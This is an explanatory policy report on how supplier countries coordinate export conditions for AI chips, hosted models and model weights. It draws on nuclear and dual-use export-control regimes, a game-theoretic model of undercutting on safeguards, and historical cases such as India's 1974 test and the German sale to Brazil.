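# Common export conditions for AI chips and models, and how suppliers might be kept from undercutting them

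## Export controls, safeguards and the suppliers of AI

Export controls are laws under which a government decides which goods, software and know-how can leave its territory, who can receive them and on what terms. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also help make weapons. In a June 2026 backgrounder, SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions, which target a particular state or firm to change its behaviour. Export controls have traditionally applied to every buyer, to keep dangerous technology from spreading, though SIPRI acknowledges that the distinction has started to blur.

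Export control laws are weaker when more than one country makes the item, because a buyer who dislikes one government's terms can try another country. Since the Cold War, supplier countries have tried to address this by agreeing on what to control and what to ask of buyers. Governments now also control exports of the chips that train and run AI models, and they face the same problem. How much of the older practice carries over depends on what AI suppliers sell and which countries they sell it from.

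### One sale, from application to delivery

An imaginary firm, Alder, makes corrosion-resistant vessels for mixing chemicals. A pesticide company abroad orders one. The same vessel could mix nerve agent, so Alder first checks its government's control list of items that need official permission to leave the country. The list describes each item by technical specifications, which for a vessel might be its volume and the alloy that lines it. Alder's vessel matches an entry, so the firm applies for an export licence, which would allow it to send this item to this buyer for this purpose. The application includes a signed statement from the pesticide company about how it will use the vessel.

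Officials then check whether the company exists, whether it has a plant that needs a vessel of this size, whether the intelligence services know anything about it, and whether another government has issued a denial notice, the message a member of an export-control group sends the others when it refuses a licence. The officials can refuse, approve, or approve on terms. Those terms are the conditions of supply, which the buyer must accept before officials approve the export. Here the pesticide company has to admit inspectors once a year, keep the vessel in a guarded building and ask before selling it on. These measures are the safeguards. Once the company signs, the officials issue the licence, and customs officers check the crate against it before the vessel ships.

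The buyer's promises still stand after Alder delivers the vessel. Suppose that three years later the pesticide company wants to sell the vessel to a firm in a third country. Under the terms of the original sale, this re-export needs the consent of Alder's government. If the company sells without it, Alder's government has no police in either country and can do little more than complain to the company's own government and refuse the next order.

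If the vessel were slightly smaller, just below the volume on the list, Alder would normally need no licence, and a buyer with something to hide could easily work this out. For such cases governments use a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when someone knows or suspects a dangerous end use. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a teaching text from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, describes two ways to trigger it. Officials can warn the exporter, or an exporter who learns of a suspicious use must tell the officials. Either way, someone has to notice the danger, so these controls depend heavily on good intelligence and careful firms.

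Chipmakers are known to design chips that fall just within export limits, which is legal. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, made two models for China, the A800 and the H800, that complied with the US limits of the time. The United States banned their export to China in October 2023. According to the research group Epoch AI, chips built for the Chinese market accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue while their export was legal.

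### What counts as undercutting

Suppose Alder has a competitor in another country, Birch, that makes an equally good vessel. Alder quotes $2 million, and its government insists on the yearly inspections. Birch quotes $2.1 million, and its government requires only a signature. The pesticide company pays the extra $100,000 and buys from Birch. Birch has undercut Alder, because it won the sale through its government's weaker safeguards. This can happen even if the buyer isn't making nerve agent. Many honest companies would pay something to keep foreign inspectors away from their trade secrets, and their vessels would also go uninspected.

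If both governments had asked for the same inspections and Birch had won with a quote of $1.8 million, that would have been ordinary price competition. Alder would be worse off, but the safeguards would be intact, so agreements among suppliers need not prevent such competition.

Real cases are less clear, because safeguards add expense and delay. A buyer who has to build a guarded room, or wait nine months for a licence, will weigh that along with the price. One test is whether Birch would still have won the order if both governments had made the same demands. Outsiders will often struggle to tell, and Alder's salespeople have an incentive to blame lax foreign rules for an order they lost on price.

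Undercutting is also more direct when Alder's government refuses the licence altogether and Birch's government grants one. The usual term in US chip policy is "backfill", which means selling a restricted buyer what another country's controls stop it from getting. Some groups of suppliers have a no-undercut rule against this, under which members promise to consult a partner before approving an export essentially identical to one that partner has denied.

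### The supplier regimes

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on what to control and on what terms, and implement the agreement through their national laws. The forerunner of today's regimes was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western states restricted sales of military and dual-use goods to the Eastern bloc during the Cold War. Four regimes operate now, and *The multilateral export control regimes* (Brockmann and Héau) gives their membership as of the end of 2023.

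Seven countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and it now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines include a list of nuclear items whose export triggers safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Since 1992, the guidelines have also covered nuclear-related dual-use goods.

The Australia Group, with 43 members, deals with materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, so it would cover Alder's vessel. It dates from 1985, a year after a UN investigation found that chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq war were made with ingredients and equipment bought in several Western states.

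The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They have agreed not to export, except on rare occasions, any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 and has 42 members. It covers conventional arms and many dual-use goods, and is the regime in which governments have discussed semiconductor controls. Unlike CoCom, it is not directed at a named adversary, and its members say they want to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and technology anywhere.

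None of the four regimes rests on a treaty. Their guidelines bind members politically but not legally, and no regime issues licences. Each government writes the common list into its own law and rules on each application itself, so two members can apply the same guideline to the same buyer and decide differently. The regimes also decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group and has been vetoing additions to the control lists. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from its 2026 yearbook, reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, have responded by putting the controls that Russia blocked in Wassenaar into their own rules. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to the other three in the 2000s, but members doubted its export record, the applications stalled, and China lost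 interest.

The US controls on chips are closer in purpose to CoCom than to Wassenaar. The regimes' lists are meant to apply to all destinations, but since 2018 the United States has placed a growing set of restrictions on one country, China, and these often go beyond anything the regimes have agreed.

### Who supplies AI

Four American companies designed nearly 97% of the AI computing power that major chip designers shipped from April to June 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Nvidia had 62.5%, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6% and AMD 4.1%, while Huawei had 3.2%. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that for most of them the top of the range is about twice the bottom, and that Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

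Nvidia's lead may be shrinking. A JPMorgan report, summarised in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*, puts Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, compared with more than 80% in 2023–2025. The rivals closing in, according to the report, are AMD and Google. Both are American, like Nvidia, so such a shift would leave the US government in charge of most licences. But it could change what there is to license, because Nvidia and AMD sell chips, while Google and Amazon mostly put theirs in their own data centres and rent them out over the internet. A customer abroad who rents has remote access, which means using chips in another country without anyone shipping them.

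The stages after design take place largely outside the United States. Taiwan's TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. That market includes chips for phones and cars, so the figures are only a rough guide to who could make AI chips in quantity.

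AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. Three companies take nearly all the revenue from it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures in The Tribune's *Samsung narrows SK hynix HBM lead as HBM4 shipments accelerate* (the shares sum to 101% because of rounding). The two Korean firms together hold more than four-fifths, though the order within the group can change quickly, as Samsung's share had been 21% three months earlier. But in DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes these stacks, the Chinese producer CXMT had 9% of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

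Chip factories depend on the companies that make their machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks it first among equipment makers, with $27.5 billion in revenue, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Tokyo Electron is Japanese and the other three are American. Because suppliers are spread across several countries, Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that produce memory and chipmaking equipment.

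China has its own supply chain. Huawei is the largest designer of AI chips there, and others include Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX. So far these firms sell mainly at home, and in April 2026 Epoch AI had no evidence of significant sales of Huawei's AI chips abroad. If that changed, China would become what the older regimes call an outside supplier, an exporter that has not joined the agreement.

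China is a minor exporter of AI chips but a major supplier of model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and let customers use these hosted models over the internet. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the leading suppliers of these open-weight models are Chinese, among them Alibaba, with its Qwen series, and DeepSeek. According to the JPMorgan report, Chinese open-weight models account for a large share of the text that AI models process. Western firms publish weights as well, including Mistral in France and, for some of their smaller models, Google and OpenAI. A club of chip-exporting governments that left out China would therefore still cover nearly all of the chips sold abroad,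 but far less of the trade in models.

### A chip, a service and a file

Of the three, an AI chip is the closest to Alder's vessel. It is a physical object from one of a few factories, and officials can count it, stop it at a border or inspect it in a data centre. It also suits a control list because engineers can measure it. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. A rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation costs around $3 million, and chips probably last three to six years, so a large buyer has to come back to the seller. Chips can also be smuggled and resold, and foreign users can use their computing power remotely while the chips stay where they are.

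With a hosted model, the weights stay with the developer. The customer sends questions and gets answers thousands of times a day, and nothing passes through customs, so a licensing system built around a single delivery has no natural point at which to step in. But because the developer keeps the weights, it can check who the customer is, watch for misuse, tighten the terms later or cut off the account. Alder can do none of this once its vessel has left. It is less clear which government's rules should apply when the developer, the data centre and the customer are in three different countries.

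A file of weights is easy to move and to copy. The version of Qwen 3.5 in JPMorgan's report has 397 billion weights, which at one byte each take up about 400 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, and every copy is just as good. Export officials have dealt with similar "intangible transfers of technology" before, such as a blueprint sent by email, and Brockmann and Héau note that the Australia Group's licensing and enforcement experts gave the subject particular attention in 2023. But someone with a blueprint must still build a factory, whereas a file of weights is the finished product. Its holder can retrain the model to remove any refusals the developer built in. Once the developer has published the file, there is no particular buyer to impose conditions on, and US export rules largely exempt published software anyway.

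The holder still needs chips, but not from any particular company. The JPMorgan report compares how fast that Qwen model runs on Nvidia's GB300 chips and on Google's chips, and Google's did well at most of the speeds tested.

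## Why suppliers undercut each other, and when an agreement not to do so holds

A government that waives a safeguard to win an order gets the money at once. Its partners can punish it only later, and only if they notice. Price-fixing firms face the same choice, and economists have a standard way to analyse it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) uses it to show how rivals can keep prices high without a contract, as long as each expects that a price cut would start a price war. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, which each supplier may be tempted to drop while the others keep theirs.

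### A third of the market for ever, or all of it for a while

Suppose Alder's country, Birch's country and a third country all make chemical vessels. Orders bring in a total profit of Π each round, which might be a year. All three governments require the same inspections and their firms are equally good, so each country earns Π/3, or Π/n if there are n suppliers.

Then Birch's government drops the inspections. Every buyer in this model prefers a vessel without inspectors, so Birch takes the whole market and earns Π a round. After k rounds the others find out and retaliate, and Birch earns nothing from then on.

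Whether this is worth doing depends on how much Birch's government cares about later rounds. The discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now, a dollar two rounds away is worth δ², and so on. A government that discounts the future at 5% a round has a δ of 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

If Birch's government keeps its word, the country earns Π/n in every round, which is worth

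(Π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ).

If it cheats, the country earns Π for k rounds and then nothing:

Π × (1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = Π × (1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ).

The agreement holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Both contain Π and 1 − δ, which cancel, leaving 1/n ≥ 1 − δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The term 1 − δᵏ is the fraction of the market's total present value that falls within the first k rounds. Birch's government can have a third of the market for ever or all of it for k rounds, so it keeps its word if those k rounds are worth no more than a third of the total.

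With three suppliers and detection after one round, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.667 for the agreement to hold. Only a very impatient government, one that discounts the next round at more than 50%, would fall below that. If detection takes four rounds, the threshold rises to the fourth root of 0.667, or 0.904, and a discount rate of 11% a round would break the agreement. More suppliers also make the agreement harder to sustain, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others.

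### Outside suppliers and harm at home

Now add an outside supplier that never asked for inspections and holds a share s of the market. The three members split what is left, so each earns (1 − s)Π/n. Suppose that a member who dropped its safeguards would win the outsider's customers too, perhaps because its vessels are better. Cheating still brings in Π a round, but honesty brings in less, and the condition becomes

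δᵏ ≥ 1 − (1 − s)/n.

If the outsider has 40% of the market, the threshold rises to 0.8 with detection after one round and to 0.946 with detection after four. At a threshold of 0.946, a government that discounts at 5% a round would keep to the agreement, but one that discounts at 6% would not. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption about the outsider's customers. If they would stay with the outsider whatever the members did, s would cancel out and the thresholds would return to 0.667 and 0.904.

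So far the only reason to keep safeguards has been money, but a government may also fear what its exports will do. Suppose each round of unsafeguarded sales does harm equal to Π/2 to Birch's own country. Cheating then brings a net gain of Π/2 a round, only one and a half times the third of Π that Birch would earn by keeping the agreement. With detection after one round, the threshold falls to 0.333. That threshold includes harm only while the cheating lasts. If the agreement's collapse led everyone to sell without safeguards, and the harm continued in every later round, the threshold would be 0.167.

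In all these cases, the agreement holds when δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/m, where m is the factor by which cheating multiplies a supplier's net gain per round.

| Case, with three members | Multiple m | Threshold for δ, found out after 1 round | Threshold for δ, found out after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider, no harm | 3 | 0.667 | 0.904 |
| Outsider with 40% of the market | 5 | 0.800 | 0.946 |
| Harm to the cheating state worth half of Π a round | 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.760 |

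The last row depends on who bears the harm. If the vessels mostly threaten other countries and Birch's country bears only a tenth of that harm, the one-round threshold is 0.649, almost the same as with no harm. A government can therefore believe that unsafeguarded exports are dangerous and still have little reason of its own to give up the sale.

### Detection, large orders and new rivals

The model assumes that firms detect cheating after exactly k rounds. In practice, a lost order doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a version in which firms can't tell a rival's cheating from a bad year. They have to punish poor sales even when nobody has cheated, because otherwise any firm could cheat and blame a bad year. With two firms, the agreement cannot hold if bad years come at least half the time. Suppliers therefore have good reason to tell each other what they have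 sold and refused, even when they have little else in common.

Large, infrequent orders also threaten such an agreement. A bigger contract raises the reward for undercutting, and a longer wait until the next one delays the punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among the sellers. A country that orders several nuclear reactors at once gives its suppliers the same incentive to undercut each other, even if it doesn't intend to.

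The prospect of a new rival has a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance each round that an outside innovator will drive the current suppliers out, a δ of 0.952 is equivalent to one of 0.857. That is still high enough to sustain the agreement if detection takes one round, but too low if it takes four. Market growth has the opposite effect because today's orders are small compared with future ones, but it also attracts new suppliers.

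### What the model leaves out

The harshest assumption is that Birch earns nothing once the others find out it has cheated. Price-fixing firms can do this to a cheater by cutting prices to cost. But if the other two governments only drop their own inspections, each country may go back to a third of the market, and Birch will have lost nothing by cheating. The agreement would then fail however patient the governments were, unless they feared the harm itself. The partners need some further punishment, such as starting a price war or refusing to sell parts to Birch.

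Real suppliers are also unequal. A country with 10% of the market would need a δ of 0.9 to resist taking all of it, even if detection took only one round. But a small supplier often can't take all of it. If its factories could at most double their output, m would be 2 and the threshold only 0.5. A large supplier with low costs has less to fear from retaliation, because it may still do well after the agreement collapses.

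Side payments can help an agreement hold. A member that loses from the agreement may stay if the others compensate it with money or concessions elsewhere. Firms can rarely arrange this without the kind of explicit agreement that competition law forbids, whereas governments can negotiate one openly. That may be why the simple model underestimates large groups' ability to keep an agreement. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that prosecuted cartels averaged six members, often of very different sizes, while the European Commission seemed to expect unspoken collusion only between two fairly similar firms. Supplier regimes are more like the prosecuted cartels because their members meet and exchange information, though the comparison is indirect.

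Finally, the model treats each country as a single player that weighs its total gains against its total losses. But the exporter's owners and workers get the profit, while the danger falls on the public, often in another country. A ministry that promotes exports may push for a sale that the defence ministry would rather lose. Still, the n in the formula counts the governments that can grant licences, because a firm can't drop a condition that its own government enforces. For AI chips, n is therefore smaller than the number of companies, since the four largest designers are all under US jurisdiction.

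### How buyers used the nuclear market

The nuclear trade provides the longest record for checking this reasoning. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that competition among suppliers helps nuclear weapons spread, and that a cartel of suppliers can stop it. Buyers play sellers off against each other and get lower prices, better equipment and looser terms. Even without an open auction, a seller will soften its terms if it knows the buyer has other options.

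In this theory, only great powers can create such a cartel, because smaller states lack the means to discipline other suppliers. The cartel keeps its members from selling the most dangerous equipment, except in special cases, and requires IAEA safeguards on the rest. For Gheorghe, the most dangerous equipment is enrichment plants, which can make bomb-grade uranium, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. A cartel works best with a single great power and worst with several. With two or more, its success also depends on how bitter their rivalry is.

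India was one of the first buyers to exploit competition among nuclear suppliers. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor. Indian officials kept the Americans unsure whether a Soviet deal existed, and later volunteered details of what Moscow could provide. They used the same approach on Britain and France, which were allies. Britain eventually supplied a reactor design that used better fuel than the French one and left India more control. India refused to put its imported plants under IAEA safeguards and made separate arrangements with each seller. It produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor and extracted it with reprocessing technology that originated in the United States.

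South Korea tried something similar slightly later and failed. In the early 1970s it approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States pressed France to withdraw and threatened to end its own nuclear trade with Seoul, while Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. By January 1976 South Korea was starting to back down. France had agreed to give up the sale only if it received compensation, a kind of side payment that the simple model omits. The pressure came mostly from one very powerful supplier that could hurt both the buyer and the rival seller, rather than from three equal countries watching each other.

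Romania is the least clear case. It also courted many sellers, and Canada offered it power reactors on such generous terms that the head of Canada's state nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 Romania bought "hot cells", shielded chambers that can be used to extract plutonium, from a French firm that offered a better price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. By then France had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the cartel in Gheorghe's account, so one member had undercut another on safeguards. Romanian scientists extracted plutonium with the hot cells in 1985. Romania gave up the effort after the Cold War. By then the group had tightened its rules, but Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had also fallen from power.

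### How much the numbers show

Besides the case studies, Gheorghe used archives and interviews in eight languages to trace the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2014. Seven of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons did so by 1974, while the superpowers' rivalry was at its worst. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, after relations had eased and the suppliers had formed their group. Between 1991 and 2014, when the United States had no equal, only North Korea acquired them, and South Africa gave up its weapons.

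The early part of this pattern is weaker than it looks. The first seven nuclear states include the United States and Britain, which are not on Gheorghe's own list of eight nuclear states whose programmes the market helped. Without those two, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years before 1975 and every eight years from then until 1990, so the rate hardly changed. It fell more after 1990, but that drop is based on a single case.

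Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants are better evidence, because suppliers control them directly. These sales were largely unrestricted until 1974, then fell steeply, and the few that followed came with strict safeguards. However, Pakistan, a supplier outside the cartel, provided enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran. Gheorghe takes this as a sign of the cartel's strength, since the two buyers had to go outside it. That is reasonable, but it also means that a determined buyer needed only one willing supplier outside the cartel.

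Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, keeps the three periods and adds cases. In it, China and Israel join India as early buyers who exploited competition among suppliers, while Brazil and Iraq came later and found the suppliers acting together. Iraq doesn't fit neatly, because the 2019 article notes that foreign help during the Cold War had aided the secret weapons programme discovered there in 1991.

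Choi (2012), in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, agrees that competition for profit spread weapons technology, but considers the Nuclear Suppliers Group too weak a cartel to keep its members' export policies consistent.

Early (2020), reviewing Gheorghe's article for H-Diplo, a forum for historians of diplomacy, accepts that the distribution of power matters but sees simpler explanations for the trends. One is that the rules against nuclear weapons grew stronger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, followed by nuclear-weapon-free zones, a test-ban treaty and a UN resolution requiring every country to have export controls. Another is that suppliers learned how risky their exports were. They didn't fully understand the risk when they handed out nuclear technology in the 1950s, but India's test in 1974 showed them what could happen.

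The timing seems to favour learning. By Gheorghe's own account, the superpowers' relations were improving in the late 1960s, yet the suppliers' group formed only after the Indian test. But learning can't fully explain the suppliers' behaviour either, since France sold Romania its hot cells four years after that test. A shared fright may get suppliers to negotiate without removing each supplier's reason to cheat.

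Gheorghe predicts that suppliers will compete more fiercely, and nuclear weapons will spread faster, as the world moves from one great power to several. Early points out that this prediction, the most distinctive part of the theory, was still untested. The article's example is Saudi Arabia, which bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and was seeking power reactors and enrichment technology from rival suppliers. Early suggested watching for a sharp rise in sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants over the following 10 to 20 years. Such a rise would be unwelcome, but it would support the theory over its rivals.

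### When rivals enforce the rules together

The cartel Gheorghe describes needs states to enforce it, and for most of the Cold War only the United States and the Soviet Union could do so, although they were enemies. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to explain why they cooperated. They argue that the NPT had to be both a bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear help, and a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Scholars had usually seen it as one or the other. In Coe and Vaynman's account, most states comply willingly because they prefer a world where few countries have the bomb. A few would build one anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them, which is practical only because there are so few.

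The superpowers also have to act together. If the United States alone punished a state for seeking nuclear weapons, it would bear the whole burden, and the Soviet Union could gain a grateful client by supporting that state. According to Coe and Vaynman, both superpowers saw advantages in helping selected allies develop nuclear weapons until well into the 1960s. Then their newly nuclear allies, France and China respectively, became harder to manage. Both superpowers grew more willing to take on the burden of enforcement, often in private and to the detriment of particular states. Coe and Vaynman support this with archival documents and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime greatly reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

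The game about vessels differs from theirs, but willing buyers make a large difference in it too. Suppose that only a quarter of the orders would move to a supplier with weaker safeguards, because the other buyers accept inspections or even want their neighbours inspected. A cheat among three suppliers would then earn one and a half times its honest share, instead of three times. If cheating is detected after one round, the threshold falls from 0.667 to 0.333. Making safeguards less of a burden for honest buyers may therefore help an agreement hold as much as watching the suppliers more closely.

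Historians have questioned how steady this collusion was. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China brought it about. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the danger both superpowers felt once each could destroy the other. The forum also shows that the superpowers were selective. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme when it needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union. A superpower's estimate of the harm evidently depended on who the buyer was and what else it wanted from that buyer at the time.

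Macdonald asks in the same forum whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, says the United States, Russia and China still share an interest in preventing a three-way arms race, but warns that their rivalry is eroding the cooperation that nonproliferation has depended on.

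## Common conditions of supply in the nuclear trade

The superpowers could stop a dangerous sale by pressuring the buyer or the seller, but they could hardly do so for every reactor, pump and load of fuel. For ordinary trade, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group rely on written conditions that each promises to demand, though the promise is not legally binding. In its own account, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the Group adds that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licences. If the Group is a cartel at all, it mainly fixes safeguards rather than prices or quantities.

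### A reactor sale under the guidelines

When a company wants to sell a power reactor to a country without nuclear weapons, the company's government first consults the trigger list, which sets out the items that trigger IAEA safeguards, under the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). The list includes whole reactors and specially designed parts, such as pressure vessels, control rods and coolant pumps, so the company can't avoid the controls by shipping the reactor in pieces. It also includes nuclear materials above set amounts, such as 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year. The guidelines apply the same scrutiny to designs and know-how as to hardware, except for information that is already public.

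The buyer's government, rather than the electricity company, must then formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device of any kind. This wording covers explosions described as peaceful, which is how India described its 1974 test.

The buyer must also have an agreement in force with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, present and future. Under these "full-scope" safeguards, inspectors can check the country's other reactors and fuel stores as well as the new plant. The buyer promises that if the agreement ends, it will accept a new one covering at least what the supplier sold and anything made with it. If the IAEA can no longer do its work there, the two governments should find another way to check, and a buyer that refuses should let the supplier take the goods back. A reactor that has run for ten years is unlikely to be shipped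 back, but the promise would at least give the supplier grounds to stop sending fuel.

The buyer's government is responsible for physical protection, such as guards and fences. But it has to agree with the supplier's government on the level of protection, in line with IAEA recommendations, and on who protects the material in transit.

The conditions also apply if the buyer re-exports the goods, which the guidelines call retransfer. The next buyer must give the same assurances as the first. For the most sensitive items, which include heavy water, weapons-usable material and enrichment or reprocessing plants, the first buyer also needs the original supplier's consent. To re-export a reactor, the first buyer needs that consent only if it doesn't require full-scope IAEA safeguards from its own customers.

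A country that meets every condition can still be refused a reactor. Under a 1994 addition to the guidelines, suppliers should approve a sale only when they are satisfied that it won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The terms are much stricter if the buyer also wants an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, follow the Group's guidelines itself and have effective export controls. It must normally accept an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. For an enrichment plant, the supplier should seek a legally binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%, and should as far as possible deliver the machines without the knowledge needed to copy them. The supplier should also consult the other members before delivering anything.

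If the buyer later tests a bomb or expels the inspectors, the suppliers are supposed to consult promptly and agree on a response. In the meantime, no supplier should undermine measures another might take, so on paper a buyer that has cheated one supplier cannot simply turn to another.

### The price of French membership

Before the Group existed, the NPT obliged its parties to demand IAEA safeguards on nuclear exports. From 1971, suppliers meeting as the Zangger Committee worked out which items this covered, but France had refused to sign the treaty and did not take part. In March 1974 a US government committee warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they expected France to undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards. The warning appears in William Burr's documentary history for the National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major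 Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

India tested its device two months later. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), the Canadian reactor that produced the plutonium had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed. The United States had supplied heavy water for it, and Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

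Kissinger chose to bring together a few major suppliers quietly rather than hold a large public conference. He needed France, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French officials feared that poorer countries would see the group as a cartel of the nuclear "haves", and that the other members would isolate France within it. In April 1975 Kissinger gave them the assurances they wanted. The suppliers would decide by consensus, their decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and their meetings would be confidential. The consensus rule and the exemption for existing contracts have caused problems for the Group ever since.

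Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany first met in London later that month. By September they disagreed mainly over how much of a buyer's nuclear programme should be inspected. Canada wanted IAEA safeguards on all of it, known as full-scope safeguards. France would accept safeguards only on the supplied plant and its products, and thought anything wider amounted to imposing the NPT on countries that had refused it. Stewart reports that British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour of full-scope safeguards and two more that would agree if France did. France was therefore the main obstacle, but Kissinger would not press the point and risk losing it from the group.

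The suppliers settled their guidelines that November and eventually published them in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). By then the group had grown to fifteen governments, all of which said in their covering letters that safeguards should no longer be part of "the field of commercial competition". The guidelines only partly achieved this. They required IAEA safeguards on the items supplied and on plants that copied sensitive technology, so a buyer could still admit inspectors to one reactor and keep them out of another. Czechoslovakia and Poland announced that they would sell only to countries with all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, but buyers who objected to that condition could go to France.

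### Competing with sensitive technology

The guidelines of the 1970s called for little more than "restraint" in supplying enrichment and reprocessing plants. While the suppliers were still negotiating them, West Germany made the largest single export deal in its history. In June 1975 it agreed to supply Brazil with eight reactors over 15 years, worth about 12 billion Deutschmarks, along with the technology for enriching and reprocessing fuel. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) traces the deal largely to domestic politics. The government wanted jobs and expected more than 100,000 hirings, while German industry wanted a foothold in a market that two American firms dominated. German willingness to transfer technology was a central advantage over French and American competitors.

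US officials had worried in the spring that the German safeguards were too loose, but George Vest, who handled the supplier talks for the State Department, called them "quite stringent" after seeing the terms. In *FRG Nuclear Sale to Brazil*, Vest wrote that the fundamental American objection was to exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology at all. West Germany had competed more by offering that technology than by requiring less inspection, so a common rule about inspections alone would not have stopped the sale.

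Britain and the Netherlands did stop one part of the deal. They co-owned the enrichment company Urenco with West Germany and vetoed the export of its centrifuges. Members of the London group had no such veto over each other's sales. West Germany instead offered an experimental enrichment process called the jet nozzle. German officials argued that Brazil could not easily use it for weapons, but as Bandarra points out, South Africa later made nuclear explosives with nozzle technology. A later CIA assessment, *The Brazil-FRG Nuclear Accord*, found the programme far behind schedule because of rising prices, uncertain technology and disputes over what counted as technology transfer. The two sides had radically scaled back enrichment and reprocessing. Cost and engineering problems may have limited the deal more than the guidelines did.

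France had agreed to sell a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. When Kissinger objected in March 1976, the French foreign minister replied that the sale was in keeping with the London principles, according to a summary in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. His position was defensible, because the guidelines set no test of restraint that the sale could fail, and France had tightened the safeguards on the plant. France gave way to American pressure and told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale. The State Department's *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978) shows that Washington was still asking for a public announcement 18 months later. Pakistan then began a secret effort to obtain the technology to finish the plant, according to documents from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

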